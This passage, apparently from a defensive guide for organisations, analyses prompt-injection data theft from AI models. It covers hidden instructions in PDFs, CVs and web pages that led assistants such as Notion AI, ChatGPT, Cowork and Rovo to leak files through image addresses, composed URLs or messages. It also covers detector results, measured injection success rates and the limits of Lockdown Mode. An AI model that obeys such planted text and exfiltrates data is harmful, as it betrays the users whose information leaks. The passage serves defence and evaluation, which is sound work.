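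Some prompts also require a judgement that the user cannot make. Notion's warning displayed the web address containing the tracker's data, but the address was long, and a recruiter would have had to recognise the data within it. Copilot Cowork had a different gap, because its designers considered messages to oneself safe and exempted them from prompts.

### Repairs, and evidence of real attacks

The table gives the main cases in order of publication.

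| Product and way out | Where the instruction was | Data reached | Did the product ask for approval? | Trials | Date reported | Repair status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer: image address | Web page, hidden text | Uploaded client file | No | Not stated | 29 November 2023 | Images and links disabled by 19 December 2023 |
| ChatGPT: image address | Uploaded document, hidden text | API keys in Google Drive | No | Not stated | Public on 6 August 2025 | Protections added, details unclear |
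| Notion 3.0: web address | PDF, hidden text | Client list | Not stated | Not stated | September 2025 | Approval for links added; web access can be turned off |
| Notion AI: image address | PDF of a CV, hidden text | Hiring tracker | Yes, but too late | Not stated | 24 December 2025 | Fixed on 7 January 2026 |
| Claude Cowork: upload | Word file, hidden text | Loan estimate | No | Not stated | 25 October 2025 for Claude's chat product; public for Cowork on 14 January 2026 | Fixed by July 2026 |
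| Copilot Cowork: message | Skill file | Links to OneDrive and SharePoint files | No | 5 of 5 worked | Public by 26 May 2026 | No fix reported |

Three of these vendors, or the people handling their reports, initially rejected the findings. Writer said the flaw was not a security issue, and Anthropic's programme closed Rehberger's report. HackerOne, which receives vulnerability reports for many companies, closed the Notion AI report as "not applicable", apparently before Notion's own staff had seen it. Notion fixed the flaw on the day PromptArmor went public. A vendor may therefore have a clean record only because reports were closed. Buyers should ask whether the vendor accepts data leaks through prompt injection as security vulnerabilities, and who decides.

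Vendors' responses also help show which demonstrations are credible. Notion confirmed the flaw in its product, and Anthropic has published its own account of the upload route, so neither case depends on the word of a company selling security. The success rates are much less certain. Only the Copilot Cowork report gives the number of trials, a very small sample of five. Researchers could also revise their hidden text until it worked, as Rehberger did, and a published success does not show how many attempts came before it.

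None of the reports on these six cases describes a theft by criminals. At least two of the tests used invented data or a demonstration account. Incident databases do not always distinguish tests from real thefts. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the ChatGPT exploit caused harm, although Bargury and Sharbat took the keys from their own demonstration.

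Companies have explicitly addressed criminal use of two other attacks. In June 2025, the security company Aim disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, knows of no real attacks that used its three routes, which Microsoft closed on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026. These statements cover particular flaws and come from the companies that made or examined the product, so they do not establish how common such thefts are.

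A real theft might also go unnoticed. Anthropic warns that when a hostile instruction gets an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful request that the agent had permission to make.

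## Screening files and relying on the model to refuse

An organisation that wants to keep its assistant's connections open can screen each file for hidden instructions before the model receives it, or rely on the model to refuse them. Much of the appeal of both methods is that staff lose no functions. But unlike deterministic controls, both depend on guessing what a piece of text is for, so their value depends on how often the guess is wrong.

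### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Software can expose hidden text by comparing the text extracted from a file with the text visible on the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes an open-source tool that does this for PDFs and web pages. The tool first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known instructions to an AI, using ten typical phrases and a small language model that recognises similar wording. It then renders the part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters. If OCR cannot find the suspicious words, the tool reports them as hidden.

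The comparison works no matter how the author hid the words. Murray made 26 test documents using nine methods, from white text to a font that draws every letter as a blank, and the tool caught all 26.

A filter that receives only the extracted text lacks this evidence, because extraction keeps only the characters. An article about prompt injection may quote an attack in visible text, as Murray's paper does several times. Once extracted, the quotation looks the same as a hidden attack, and the filter can distinguish them only by clues in the surrounding sentences.

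Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, after OCR misread unusual characters or very small print. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. The tool also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents Murray had collected, and it correctly did not flag six in which the instruction was visible.

The perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it sounds because Murray found most of them by searching Google for phrases common in hidden prompts, and the tool looks for much the same phrases. An instruction with unusual wording might not have entered the sample, and the tool's first step might miss it too.

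PhantomLint also depends on finding an instruction, so it would probably miss most of the injected CVs in hireEZ's collection, which contained only hidden data. Zhang and colleagues designed two detectors for that case. The first looks for text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly the colour of its background, or rendered with almost no ink. A language model then judges whether somebody hid that text on purpose. The second gives the rendered page and the extracted text to a model that can read images, and the model lists the differences. General-purpose injection detectors did poorly on CVs that the researchers had labelled by hand, because the hidden text was only a small part of a long, ordinary document. hireEZ now runs both new detectors in its products.

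Screening for hidden text has to allow for harmless cases. A searchable scan, for example, usually has an invisible layer of recognised text behind the picture of the page. A check that looks only for invisible text would flag it, but one that compares the file's text with the rendered page should not, because the same words are visible in the picture.

### A controlled test of PDF detectors

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a much larger test. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, including memos, invoices and course handouts, and turned them into 29,322 PDFs. They put hidden instructions in 9,774 of these and left the other 19,548 clean. Many of the clean files were harmless counterparts of injected files, made from the same document so that a detector could not succeed merely by recognising patterns left by the generator. They held back 2,919 files for the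 final test and kept all versions of a document out of training if any were in the test.

The best detector combined the extracted text with features of the PDF's structure, such as how much text was tiny or off the page. It caught 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. PromptGuard, a filter from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the injected files.

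That gap overstates the value of looking at structure, because PromptGuard was used ready-made, whereas the combined detector had trained on 23,766 files from the same generator as the test files. Structure was also a weak guide by itself. The two trained models that used only structure had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.96 for the combined detector. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

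A simple text-only model trained on the same files scored perfectly, but only because it had learned to spot markers that the generator placed around every hidden message. Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted this result and removed the markers from the combined detector's input. They also retrained that detector with shuffled labels, and its performance fell to chance, as it should if the original labels were informative.

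The files were still synthetic, one page long and based on only fourteen templates, with no scans or documents from real offices. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also tested the detector on hiding methods they had left out of training. It worked on several of them but failed on messages spelled out as acrostics, rating the injected file as more suspicious than its clean counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With another unfamiliar method, which used tiny characters, it ranked every pair correctly but still did poorly at classifying files as clean or injected.

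### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose an organisation's staff upload 100,000 files in a year and 10 of them are hostile. At the rates from CrackedPDFs, the detector would catch about 10 hostile files and flag about 4,000 clean ones, or 4% of the clean files. Only about one alarm in 400 would be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 335 hours, and a person who has dismissed several hundred false alarms is likely to check the next one less carefully.

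The detector in this example already catches almost everything, so a better catch rate would barely help. The organisation needs fewer false alarms or fewer files to search. At PhantomLint's false-alarm rate of 0.09%, the same 100,000 uploads would produce about 90 false alarms, which one person could review in a day. But that rate is based on three false alarms, all in academic papers, and it could be higher for invoices or poor scans.

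Where hidden text is more common, a larger share of the alarms are real. If 1% of CVs contain a hidden injection, as in hireEZ's collection, then screening 100,000 of them would give about 1,000 catches for the same 4,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be real. A recruiter and an accounts department could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same detector is worth using. Nobody has measured the CrackedPDFs detector on CVs, so this calculation shows only how much the result depends on the share of hostile files.

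Screening also takes time. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one such laptop would need 79 days to screen 100,000 papers. An organisation could use more machines, but a person who attaches a file to a chat won't want to wait a minute before asking about it.

### A faster scanner for sorting files

Liu and Ming built a scanner that reads a PDF's internal commands instead of rendering the page. It looks for structures that can make the extracted text differ from what appears on the page, regardless of the text's content. On academic papers, it averaged less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same hardware.

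They ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 papers from security and AI conferences to see how often ordinary files would trigger it. For each family of mismatch, the table gives the share of files with at least one finding. A finding counts as high-confidence when the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches one of the 25 known kinds, but even a high-confidence finding is not evidence of hostile intent.

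| Family of mismatch | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence | Academic papers, any finding | Academic papers, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |
| Changed reading order | 1.53% | 0.00% | 3.08% | 0.00% |

One file can appear in several rows, so the rates cannot be added to give a total. The high figure for fonts in academic papers comes mostly from LaTeX, a typesetting system that often embeds fonts without the table that matches shapes to characters. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these findings at random, and all were harmless. A university that blocked every flagged file would turn away about one paper in fifteen because of its fonts.

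Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner for triage and running a slower comparison of page and text only on the files it flags, which keeps the processing time manageable. Hidden and replaced text are the families most useful for carrying instructions, and on the web PDFs they would account for at most 940 flagged files in 100,000. The scan would take about eight hours on one machine, and rendering and OCR for the flagged files would take roughly another five.

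The scanner's catch rate is much less certain. It flagged all 25 of Liu and Ming's own test files, but they had written each rule with a particular test file in mind. When they tried it on seven samples from someone else's testing toolkit, it flagged five. The two files it missed carried text in metadata and in zero-width characters, which the scanner's rules do not cover. Nobody has published its catch rate on hostile files found in real use.

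Filters built into document software can be even narrower. OpenDataLoader, an extraction program, advertises protection against prompt injection in PDFs, but in the tested configuration it stopped only 3 of the 11 kinds of hidden text. The file handling behind the Kimi model mostly dropped whole hidden paragraphs, but it often let through short hidden fragments within a visible line. Such a fragment has little room for an instruction, but it can change a reference code or a price.

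### Hidden instructions in real files

Most known cases are attempts to win a favourable judgement. Of the 113 real documents in Murray's collection, 65 were CVs and 42 were academic preprints (papers posted before formal review). The others were theses, blog posts and a book chapter.

The preprints first drew attention in July 2025, when Nikkei Asia found hidden text in papers from researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal. The text told AI reviewers to be positive. Zhicheng Lin, who analysed the affair, identified 18 such manuscripts. Some authors claimed that they had set a trap for reviewers who let an AI do their work. Lin rejected this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and a trap only needs to reveal the use of AI. Murray found one paper that matches the authors' explanation. Its hidden text asked an AI reviewer to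 use a particular phrase so that the authors could recognise a machine-written review. A scanner cannot distinguish such a trap from a request for a positive review by checking the colour of the text.

Recruiters also find hidden instructions in job applications. According to Search Engine Journal, Stanford researcher Ya'el Courtney found them in several applications for a laboratory technician job in July 2026. Some told the AI not to reveal that they existed. In hireEZ's data, the share of CVs with hidden instructions rose sharply in 2024 and then dipped slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such CVs kept growing because more people applied.

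Courts have begun to punish the practice. The Connecticut litigant filed the tiny white text on 24 July 2026. A week later, the court issued a warning about concealed text and set a hearing for 4 August. The litigant hid more text on the morning of the hearing. Judge Walter Spader Jr. ruled on 6 August that the attempt was improper even though it had failed. The court withdrew the litigant's right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a Brazilian court that does use AI tools and fined two lawyers for white text telling its AI systems not to challenge their petition.

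Attempts to take data are much harder to find in these collections. The nearest example is a web page in Murray's study whose hidden text instructed an AI to send whatever it was working on to the page author's site. Murray thinks it was meant to record visits by AI systems. Another page contained an instruction for the AI to delete all data.

Thieves may still use the method. Murray found documents through a public search engine, and Zhang and colleagues studied CVs, where the sender wants a job. Neither collection would include a hostile file sent privately to one company. Nobody knows how many ordinary uploads contain an instruction to steal data, so the figure of ten in 100,000 is an assumption, and an organisation that repeats the calculation should try several values.

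### How often current models follow planted instructions

Models have become much better at refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The new model also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI has retired an older test of injections that arrive through connectors because recent models nearly always pass it.

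The internal figure probably makes the model look a little more resistant to attack than it is, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then measured it with tests based on GPT-Red. Defences of every kind do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

An outside company, Gray Swan, ran a harder test. It used 1,810 selected attacks from its IPI Arena, designed to make an agent steal data, destroy it or spend money while coding, using tools or operating a computer. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a vendor's own test, although Gray Swan works closely with the vendors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of Gray Swan's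 public competitions, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies helped write it.

Results for other vendors are less complete. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. A public leaderboard, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, has comparable figures for five models as of May 2026. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other three in between. All five have newer successors, so these figures are more useful for showing how widely models differ than for choosing which one to buy now.

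None of these tests isolates the case of a person who uploads a file and asks for a summary. The closest large experiment gave far worse results. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 real academic papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them, according to Search Engine Journal. Instructions to write a favourable review, to refuse the task, and to direct the human reviewer to an outside web address each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both. In this experiment, the link served only to alert the conference organiser.

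The failure rates of 0.21% and 98% can both be accurate because the tests differ. In the system-card tests, the planted text tries to redirect an agent towards something the user never asked for, which OpenAI has trained its models hard to resist. In a review, a planted sentence about how to judge the paper is close to the user's task, as the hidden sixth problem was in Howard's algebra quiz. Torrielli's study appeared in July 2026 and so tested models from before GPT-6 Astra, which may also explain part of the gap. However, gentic.news' *Frontier AI Models Resist Prompt Injection Attacks in Grading, New Study Finds* summarises a study in which hidden instructions did not significantly bias the grades that leading models gave, though smaller and older models were easier to sway. This summary is second-hand, so it deserves less weight. An organisation whose assistant ranks bids or applicants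 should not assume that a good score on data-theft tests carries over to its own task.

A model can also disclose data when no attacker is involved, and resistance to injection does not prevent such leaks. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra workplace tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but could still be completed safely. Without instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, Astra exposed data it should not have in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With those instructions, which users get by default, Astra's rate was 4.5%. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so everyday rates should be lower.

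### One attempt and many attempts

A single-attempt success rate is the chance that an attack works on one try. A repeated-attempt rate is the chance that at least one of several tries works, which matters more when an attacker can keep sending files. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.21%, this is about 3% for 15 tries and 88% for 1,000.

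Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as some older figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries, according to SuperAlign, which reproduces results from Anthropic's tests. The formula gives more than 99% after only 25 tries. Attacks evidently kept failing in some scenarios, however often they were repeated, and succeeded easily in others. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-try figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 tries, with or without safeguards, so a score for one way of using a model is a poor guide to its security in another.

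A buyer therefore cannot calculate one rate from the other and should ask the vendor for both, along with the number of attempts and the type of task. A claim of "99.8% resistant" could apply only to attackers who make a single attempt.

Whether a 0.21% success rate is low enough depends on the number of attempts. If an organisation receives ten hostile files a year and its assistant reads each one once, the formula gives about a 2% chance that any will work, which many organisations would accept. If 500 employees ask about the same hostile file in a shared folder, each reading is another attempt, and the chance rises to about 65%. It could be much lower if the model reacts to that file the same way every time, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it. An attacker who sends one file to 10,000 organisations could expect about 21 of their assistants to obey it, and those assistants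 would still have all their connections open.

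## What lockdown settings switch off

People who design lockdown settings assume that a model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction, so they remove the functions it would use to send data out. Even if the buyer's assistant follows the instructions hidden in the supplier's PDF, the software around the model does not request the attacker's web address. That route stays blocked whether the model obeys one hidden instruction in 500 or nearly all of them.

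Removing a whole function is also more reliable than filtering out bad requests, as ChatGPT's check on image addresses was meant to do. Blocking all outside images makes such a check unnecessary, but users lose harmless images too.

Lockdown Mode turns some ChatGPT features off entirely because OpenAI could not give strong deterministic guarantees that data would be safe, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Web browsing still works in a limited form, but deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, is turned off.

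### From business plans to personal accounts

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for the ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. The company intended it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it.

On 4 June, OpenAI began offering its lockdown setting to personal accounts and to ChatGPT Business accounts that companies can set up themselves. By then OpenAI was describing it more broadly, as an option for people and teams who wanted a more conservative ChatGPT when working with sensitive information.

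OpenAI's descriptions of who can use Lockdown Mode differ slightly. The *ChatGPT release notes* for 4 June describe it as available to all logged-in users. According to the current help page, availability depends on the account, the workspace, the administrator's settings and the progress of the rollout. Anyone planning to rely on Lockdown Mode should check that it appears in the relevant accounts.

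OpenAI has also softened its description of what the setting achieves. In February, the help page referred to "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker (quoted in Privacy Guides, *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). By 5 June, it described the mode as designed to help prevent the final stage of a theft "by limiting outbound network requests" (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI Help*, 2026). The page still uses the newer wording, which is more accurate because some outside connections can stay open in Lockdown Mode.

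### The functions it limits

The table follows OpenAI's help page as of early December 2026. The last column relates each restriction to the routes by which data leaked in published tests.

| Function | What happens in Lockdown Mode | Way out this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages | Requests to an attacker's web address |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Image addresses that carry data |
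| Deep research | Off | Web addresses opened during the research |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user | Off | Addresses opened, forms submitted and messages sent on those sites |
| Network access from Canvas, a panel for writing and coding | Users cannot approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes there | Requests made by that code |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis | Requests for files at an attacker's address |
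| Connectors on personal and self-serve Business accounts | ChatGPT cannot use live access or make changes where these conflict with the mode's protections | Requests, messages and edits that reach an outside service |
| Connectors in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which connectors and actions to allow | Only those that the administrator closes |

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still browse, but it reads from a cache of pages OpenAI has already collected instead of contacting the website. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a site's owner cannot learn anything from the address the model asked for. Pages may be out of date or missing from the cache. Caching also does not remove hidden instructions, so a stored copy may contain them just as the original did.

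The restriction on images applies to those that come from the web. Users can still upload pictures, and ChatGPT can still generate them.

Users can normally allow code in Canvas to use the network, but Lockdown Mode removes that choice. Since Claude Code users approved nearly every permission request they saw, blocking access outright is probably safer than wording the request better.

The restriction on file downloads applies to files that ChatGPT would fetch itself. A user who wants ChatGPT to analyse a spreadsheet from a government website can still download the file and upload it.

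Connectors are the least predictable part. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, OpenAI blocks live access and write actions (those that change something in the other service) "when those actions conflict with its security protections". Users cannot tell from that condition which connectors will work. OpenAI does say that its shopping agents and Finances, which links ChatGPT to a person's financial accounts, will not work.

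### What stays on

Lockdown Mode leaves several functions alone:

- **File uploads.** Users can still give ChatGPT a PDF or Word file, including one with hidden text.
- **Memory.** ChatGPT can still use what it remembers about the user, which may include private data.
- **Conversation sharing.** Users can still share a chat with other people.
- **Use of conversations for training.** Whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to improve its models depends on a separate setting.
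- **Codex's network access.** OpenAI's coding agent can contact the same outside addresses as before.

Uploads have to stay on for the assistant to summarise documents. Whether memory should stay on is more debatable. If someone keeps Lockdown Mode on for sensitive work but turns it off for an occasional chat, ChatGPT may still bring private details from earlier chats into that one. Memory has two controls of its own, and a cautious user may want to turn both off.

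Conversation sharing can also expose data, but the user has to decide to share, whereas an image can load by itself. Even then, a user who shares a long chat may not remember everything in it.

The exception for Codex is easy to overlook because Codex is no longer a separate tool for programmers. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding it to the ChatGPT mobile app on every plan, including the free one, so an employee could have an assistant with restricted connections and a coding agent with open ones in the same app.

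Codex has its own network settings, and putting a user in Lockdown Mode does not change them. The screen that OpenAI showed in February has a switch for internet access, an allowlist of domains and a choice of permitted request types. An organisation that wants to cut Codex off from the internet has to use these settings as well.

### Who can turn it on and off

On a personal account, the user turns on Lockdown Mode in the security settings. They can later turn it off for a single chat, from the chat's menu or, on the web, from a label in the message box, while other chats stay restricted. This is convenient for someone who needs one live web page, but they have to check whether the chat contains anything private before turning the mode off.

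Self-serve Business accounts work the same way. A small company on that plan depends on each employee to turn the setting on and leave it on when a restriction gets in the way.

In a managed workspace, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, an administrator creates a role, designates it as a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. Its restrictions override permissions from other roles, so deep research stays off for a member with a Lockdown Mode role even if another role allows it. To restore deep research, a workspace owner must remove the member from the Lockdown Mode role, which may lift all the other restrictions too.

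In its instructions for personal and self-serve accounts, OpenAI explains how to turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat. In a general answer further down the same page, it says users can do this but doesn't specify an account type. An administrator can check whether the option appears by signing in as a member with the Lockdown Mode role.

Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every connector. OpenAI leaves that decision to administrators in managed workspaces because some important work depends on connectors. Administrators can allow particular actions within a connector, such as reading files but not changing them. OpenAI also ranks connectors and actions by risk to help administrators choose.

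If an Enterprise workspace already allows a connector that sends messages, that connector may keep working after an administrator assigns an employee the Lockdown Mode role. Data could then have more ways to leave that employee's account than it would from a free account in Lockdown Mode. The administrator has to check which connectors the role allows before treating the employee as protected.

Eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators can also review records of connector activity through OpenAI's compliance service. Lockdown Mode does not change which records are available, and an organisation that wants to know whether a permitted connector has sent something out needs to arrange access to the service separately.

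### Changes to ChatGPT since February

A list of restricted functions can mislead an administrator about what staff now use, because ChatGPT has changed. On 28 May, OpenAI removed Canvas from its GPT-5.5 models and moved writing and coding into blocks within ordinary answers. Paying users could keep Canvas for a limited time through older models, so the restriction on it may now affect few people. Check Point used a flaw in the new code blocks' web-page previews to bypass Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

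OpenAI has also added products that can use outside connections. ChatGPT Work can use connectors, create documents and operate a browser. Dots, introduced on 29 September, are agents that keep working between conversations. Each has a computer in the cloud, and users can give it access to their connectors. ChatGPT Sites lets people build and publish websites, some of which can use connected services.

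The Lockdown Mode help page does not mention Work, dots or Sites. It does mention Finances, which OpenAI launched in May, so the page covers at least one product newer than the original announcement. Turning off agent mode may not turn off dots, even though both are agents, because Codex is also an agent and OpenAI explicitly leaves its network access unchanged. Until OpenAI states whether Lockdown Mode disconnects Work, dots and Sites, it is safer for an administrator to assume that they remain connected.

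Enterprise administrators can limit some of these features without Lockdown Mode by leaving three defaults unchanged. Dots, a beta feature in Enterprise, are off by default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, public publishing of Sites and the permission for a Site to use a connected service are also off by default.

Other additions need more attention because they are meant to send messages. Enterprise teams can set up recurring tasks that post updates to an approved Slack channel. They can also add ChatGPT to Slack or Microsoft Teams, where everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies. An administrator approves these connections, but also has to know who is in the channel, because a post leaves the organisation if a supplier's staff are members.

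Since 8 October, administrators have been able to choose, for each role, whether a plugin is available, installed or disabled. Plugins can combine reusable instructions with connectors. A company could give people in Lockdown Mode fewer plugins than everybody else, but it would still need to check the permissions of the connectors those plugins use.

The Lockdown Mode help page describes sources that an administrator manages and OpenAI indexes in advance. ChatGPT searches the index instead of contacting the other service for each question, which can reduce outside requests. This seems to have been a useful compromise, but OpenAI retired its administrator-managed sync connectors on 16 October and now directs customers to live connectors for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams.

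If the help page is referring to those retired connectors, administrators can no longer choose a stored index for these services and must either allow a live connection or go without one. OpenAI has added controls that, where enabled in a workspace, limit which content the live Google Drive, Teams and Outlook connectors can reach. They can keep sensitive files away from the assistant, but they do not close the connection.

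### Elevated Risk labels

In February, OpenAI also began putting an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features of ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. The label warns users but does not restrict what the features can do. For example, a developer who gives Codex network access sees the label with an explanation of the risks and when such access is appropriate.

OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that a labelled feature carries risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. OpenAI offers these features as optional early access, without the standard representations and warranties that cover its generally available services. The label may therefore matter to an organisation's lawyers even if users would ignore it, and whoever enables the feature should tell them.

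OpenAI may remove a label once it considers the risk reasonably mitigated. That could happen because a model has become better at refusing injections, even if OpenAI has added no deterministic control, so administrators have reason to ask what changed when a label disappears. A feature without a label may still have an outside connection, since OpenAI described the original set of labeled features as a short list.

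### How much protection OpenAI claims

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent data from leaving. It says that data may still leave through enabled connectors, unforeseen combinations of functions and newly discovered techniques, and that the mode does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT reads.

An organisation can reduce the risk from connectors by enabling fewer of them. It has much less control over the other two risks, because they depend on how OpenAI builds and changes ChatGPT. A deterministic control can fail if the software that enforces it contains mistakes. Check Point found a gap in how ChatGPT handled pop-up windows, so it did not need to persuade a model to ignore the rules.

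Willison wrote that the design "looks really good to me", chiefly because it stops data from leaving and does so without relying on an AI system's judgement, which a sufficiently devious instruction could subvert.

Willison also argued that if some users need Lockdown Mode to protect their data, then ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attacker. Ordinary ChatGPT does have sandboxing, monitoring and checks on web addresses, and its models refuse most injections, but OpenAI acknowledges in its Elevated Risk labels that existing safeguards do not fully deal with the problem. Willison's inference seems right, though it doesn't show how likely an ordinary user is to meet such an attacker.

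OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, defended leaving the setting optional. In a post that Willison quotes, he argued that losing some functions is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk. The kind of data people handle matters most when an organisation decides who should have the setting. A junior buyer with access to every supplier contract would not fit the February description of executives and security teams, but may have more to lose through an assistant than many executives.

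### Comparing settings for other assistants

Lockdown Mode applies many restrictions through one setting. Other products let administrators control some connections separately, as Notion does with web access for its agents. A company that uses Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini should compare the combined effect of such controls, whatever the vendor calls them, with the functions in the table above.

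An administrator using Claude needs to know whether code can reach the network and what each permitted address accepts, because the Cowork attack used Anthropic's own interface. Claude's chat product, Cowork and Claude Code run code in different environments, so the administrator should check each one separately.

Turning off web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot may not be enough if the product can still load outside images, as it did in the ReLeak demonstration. Copilot Cowork needs a separate check, particularly of the messages it can send without the user's approval.

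Researchers once got data out of Bard through Google's own domains, so a setting that blocks other companies' sites but allows every Google address could lead to the same kind of leak. A Gemini administrator should ask whether the product can load images or open addresses on those domains.

For all three, the administrator should find out whether an ordinary user can reverse the setting, whether it covers the vendor's other agents, and how it handles web access. A product that reads stored copies of pages, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode, remains more useful than one with no web access, but the vendor has to confirm that a request for a page with no stored copy does not go to the live site.

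## Checking whether a closed setting stays closed

An administrator can turn off every outside connection a vendor lists and still leave one open. The setting may cover fewer tools than its name suggests, or the software behind it may have a gap the vendor missed. In 2026, researchers disclosed a case of the first kind in Atlassian's Rovo assistant and several of the second kind in ChatGPT.

### Rovo opened web addresses with web search off

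Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its AI assistant, Rovo, works across both and can reach other services through connectors. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak that this setting did not stop. A user uploaded a backlog management guide that contained a hidden instruction, and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the task required. It then added what it had found to a web address on the attacker's site and opened that address without asking for approval. The tickets and documents appeared in the site's log.

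Rovo had one tool for searching the web and another for opening the results. According to PromptArmor, the setting removed only the search tool, so Rovo could still open any address, including one the model had just composed. The Hacker News checked Atlassian's page about the setting and found nothing on whether the setting covers requests that Rovo composes and makes by itself. The setting may therefore have worked as Atlassian intended, but an administrator could not have learned from that page that Rovo could still reach outside addresses.

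PromptArmor is the only source for the web-search finding. Another security company, Varonis, independently got Rovo to collect internal data and send it to an outside server, which makes the general behaviour more credible. But Varonis did this through a link, and its result does not confirm that the setting failed.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian replied two days later with thanks and a case number. PromptArmor followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August, while Rovo was still vulnerable. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix.

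Readers could easily mistake Atlassian's 8 July repair for a fix to this problem. It addressed a flaw found by Varonis, in which one click on a link loaded an attacker's instructions into Rovo. Neither company's disclosure establishes whether the repair also affected instructions in uploaded files, and PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later. Until Atlassian confirms a repair, an organisation should assume that data can still leave by this route when web search is turned off.

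The Atlassian Community forum post *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* gives the short answer "No". Its author appears to be Valeri Colon of Connect Centric, whom a reader thanked for the series on 8 April. The forum labels Colon a Community Champion, not a member of Atlassian's staff, so the post is one experienced user's opinion. It also predates PromptArmor's report.

Colon argues that Rovo treats malicious text in a file as data rather than commands, and that it checks the user's permissions. PromptArmor's test contradicts the first claim. The second is true, but the check did not prevent the leak because the user was allowed to read every ticket that leaked. Colon recommends that anyone who needs formal confirmation file a support ticket. This is good advice, although PromptArmor's experience suggests the answer could take a while.

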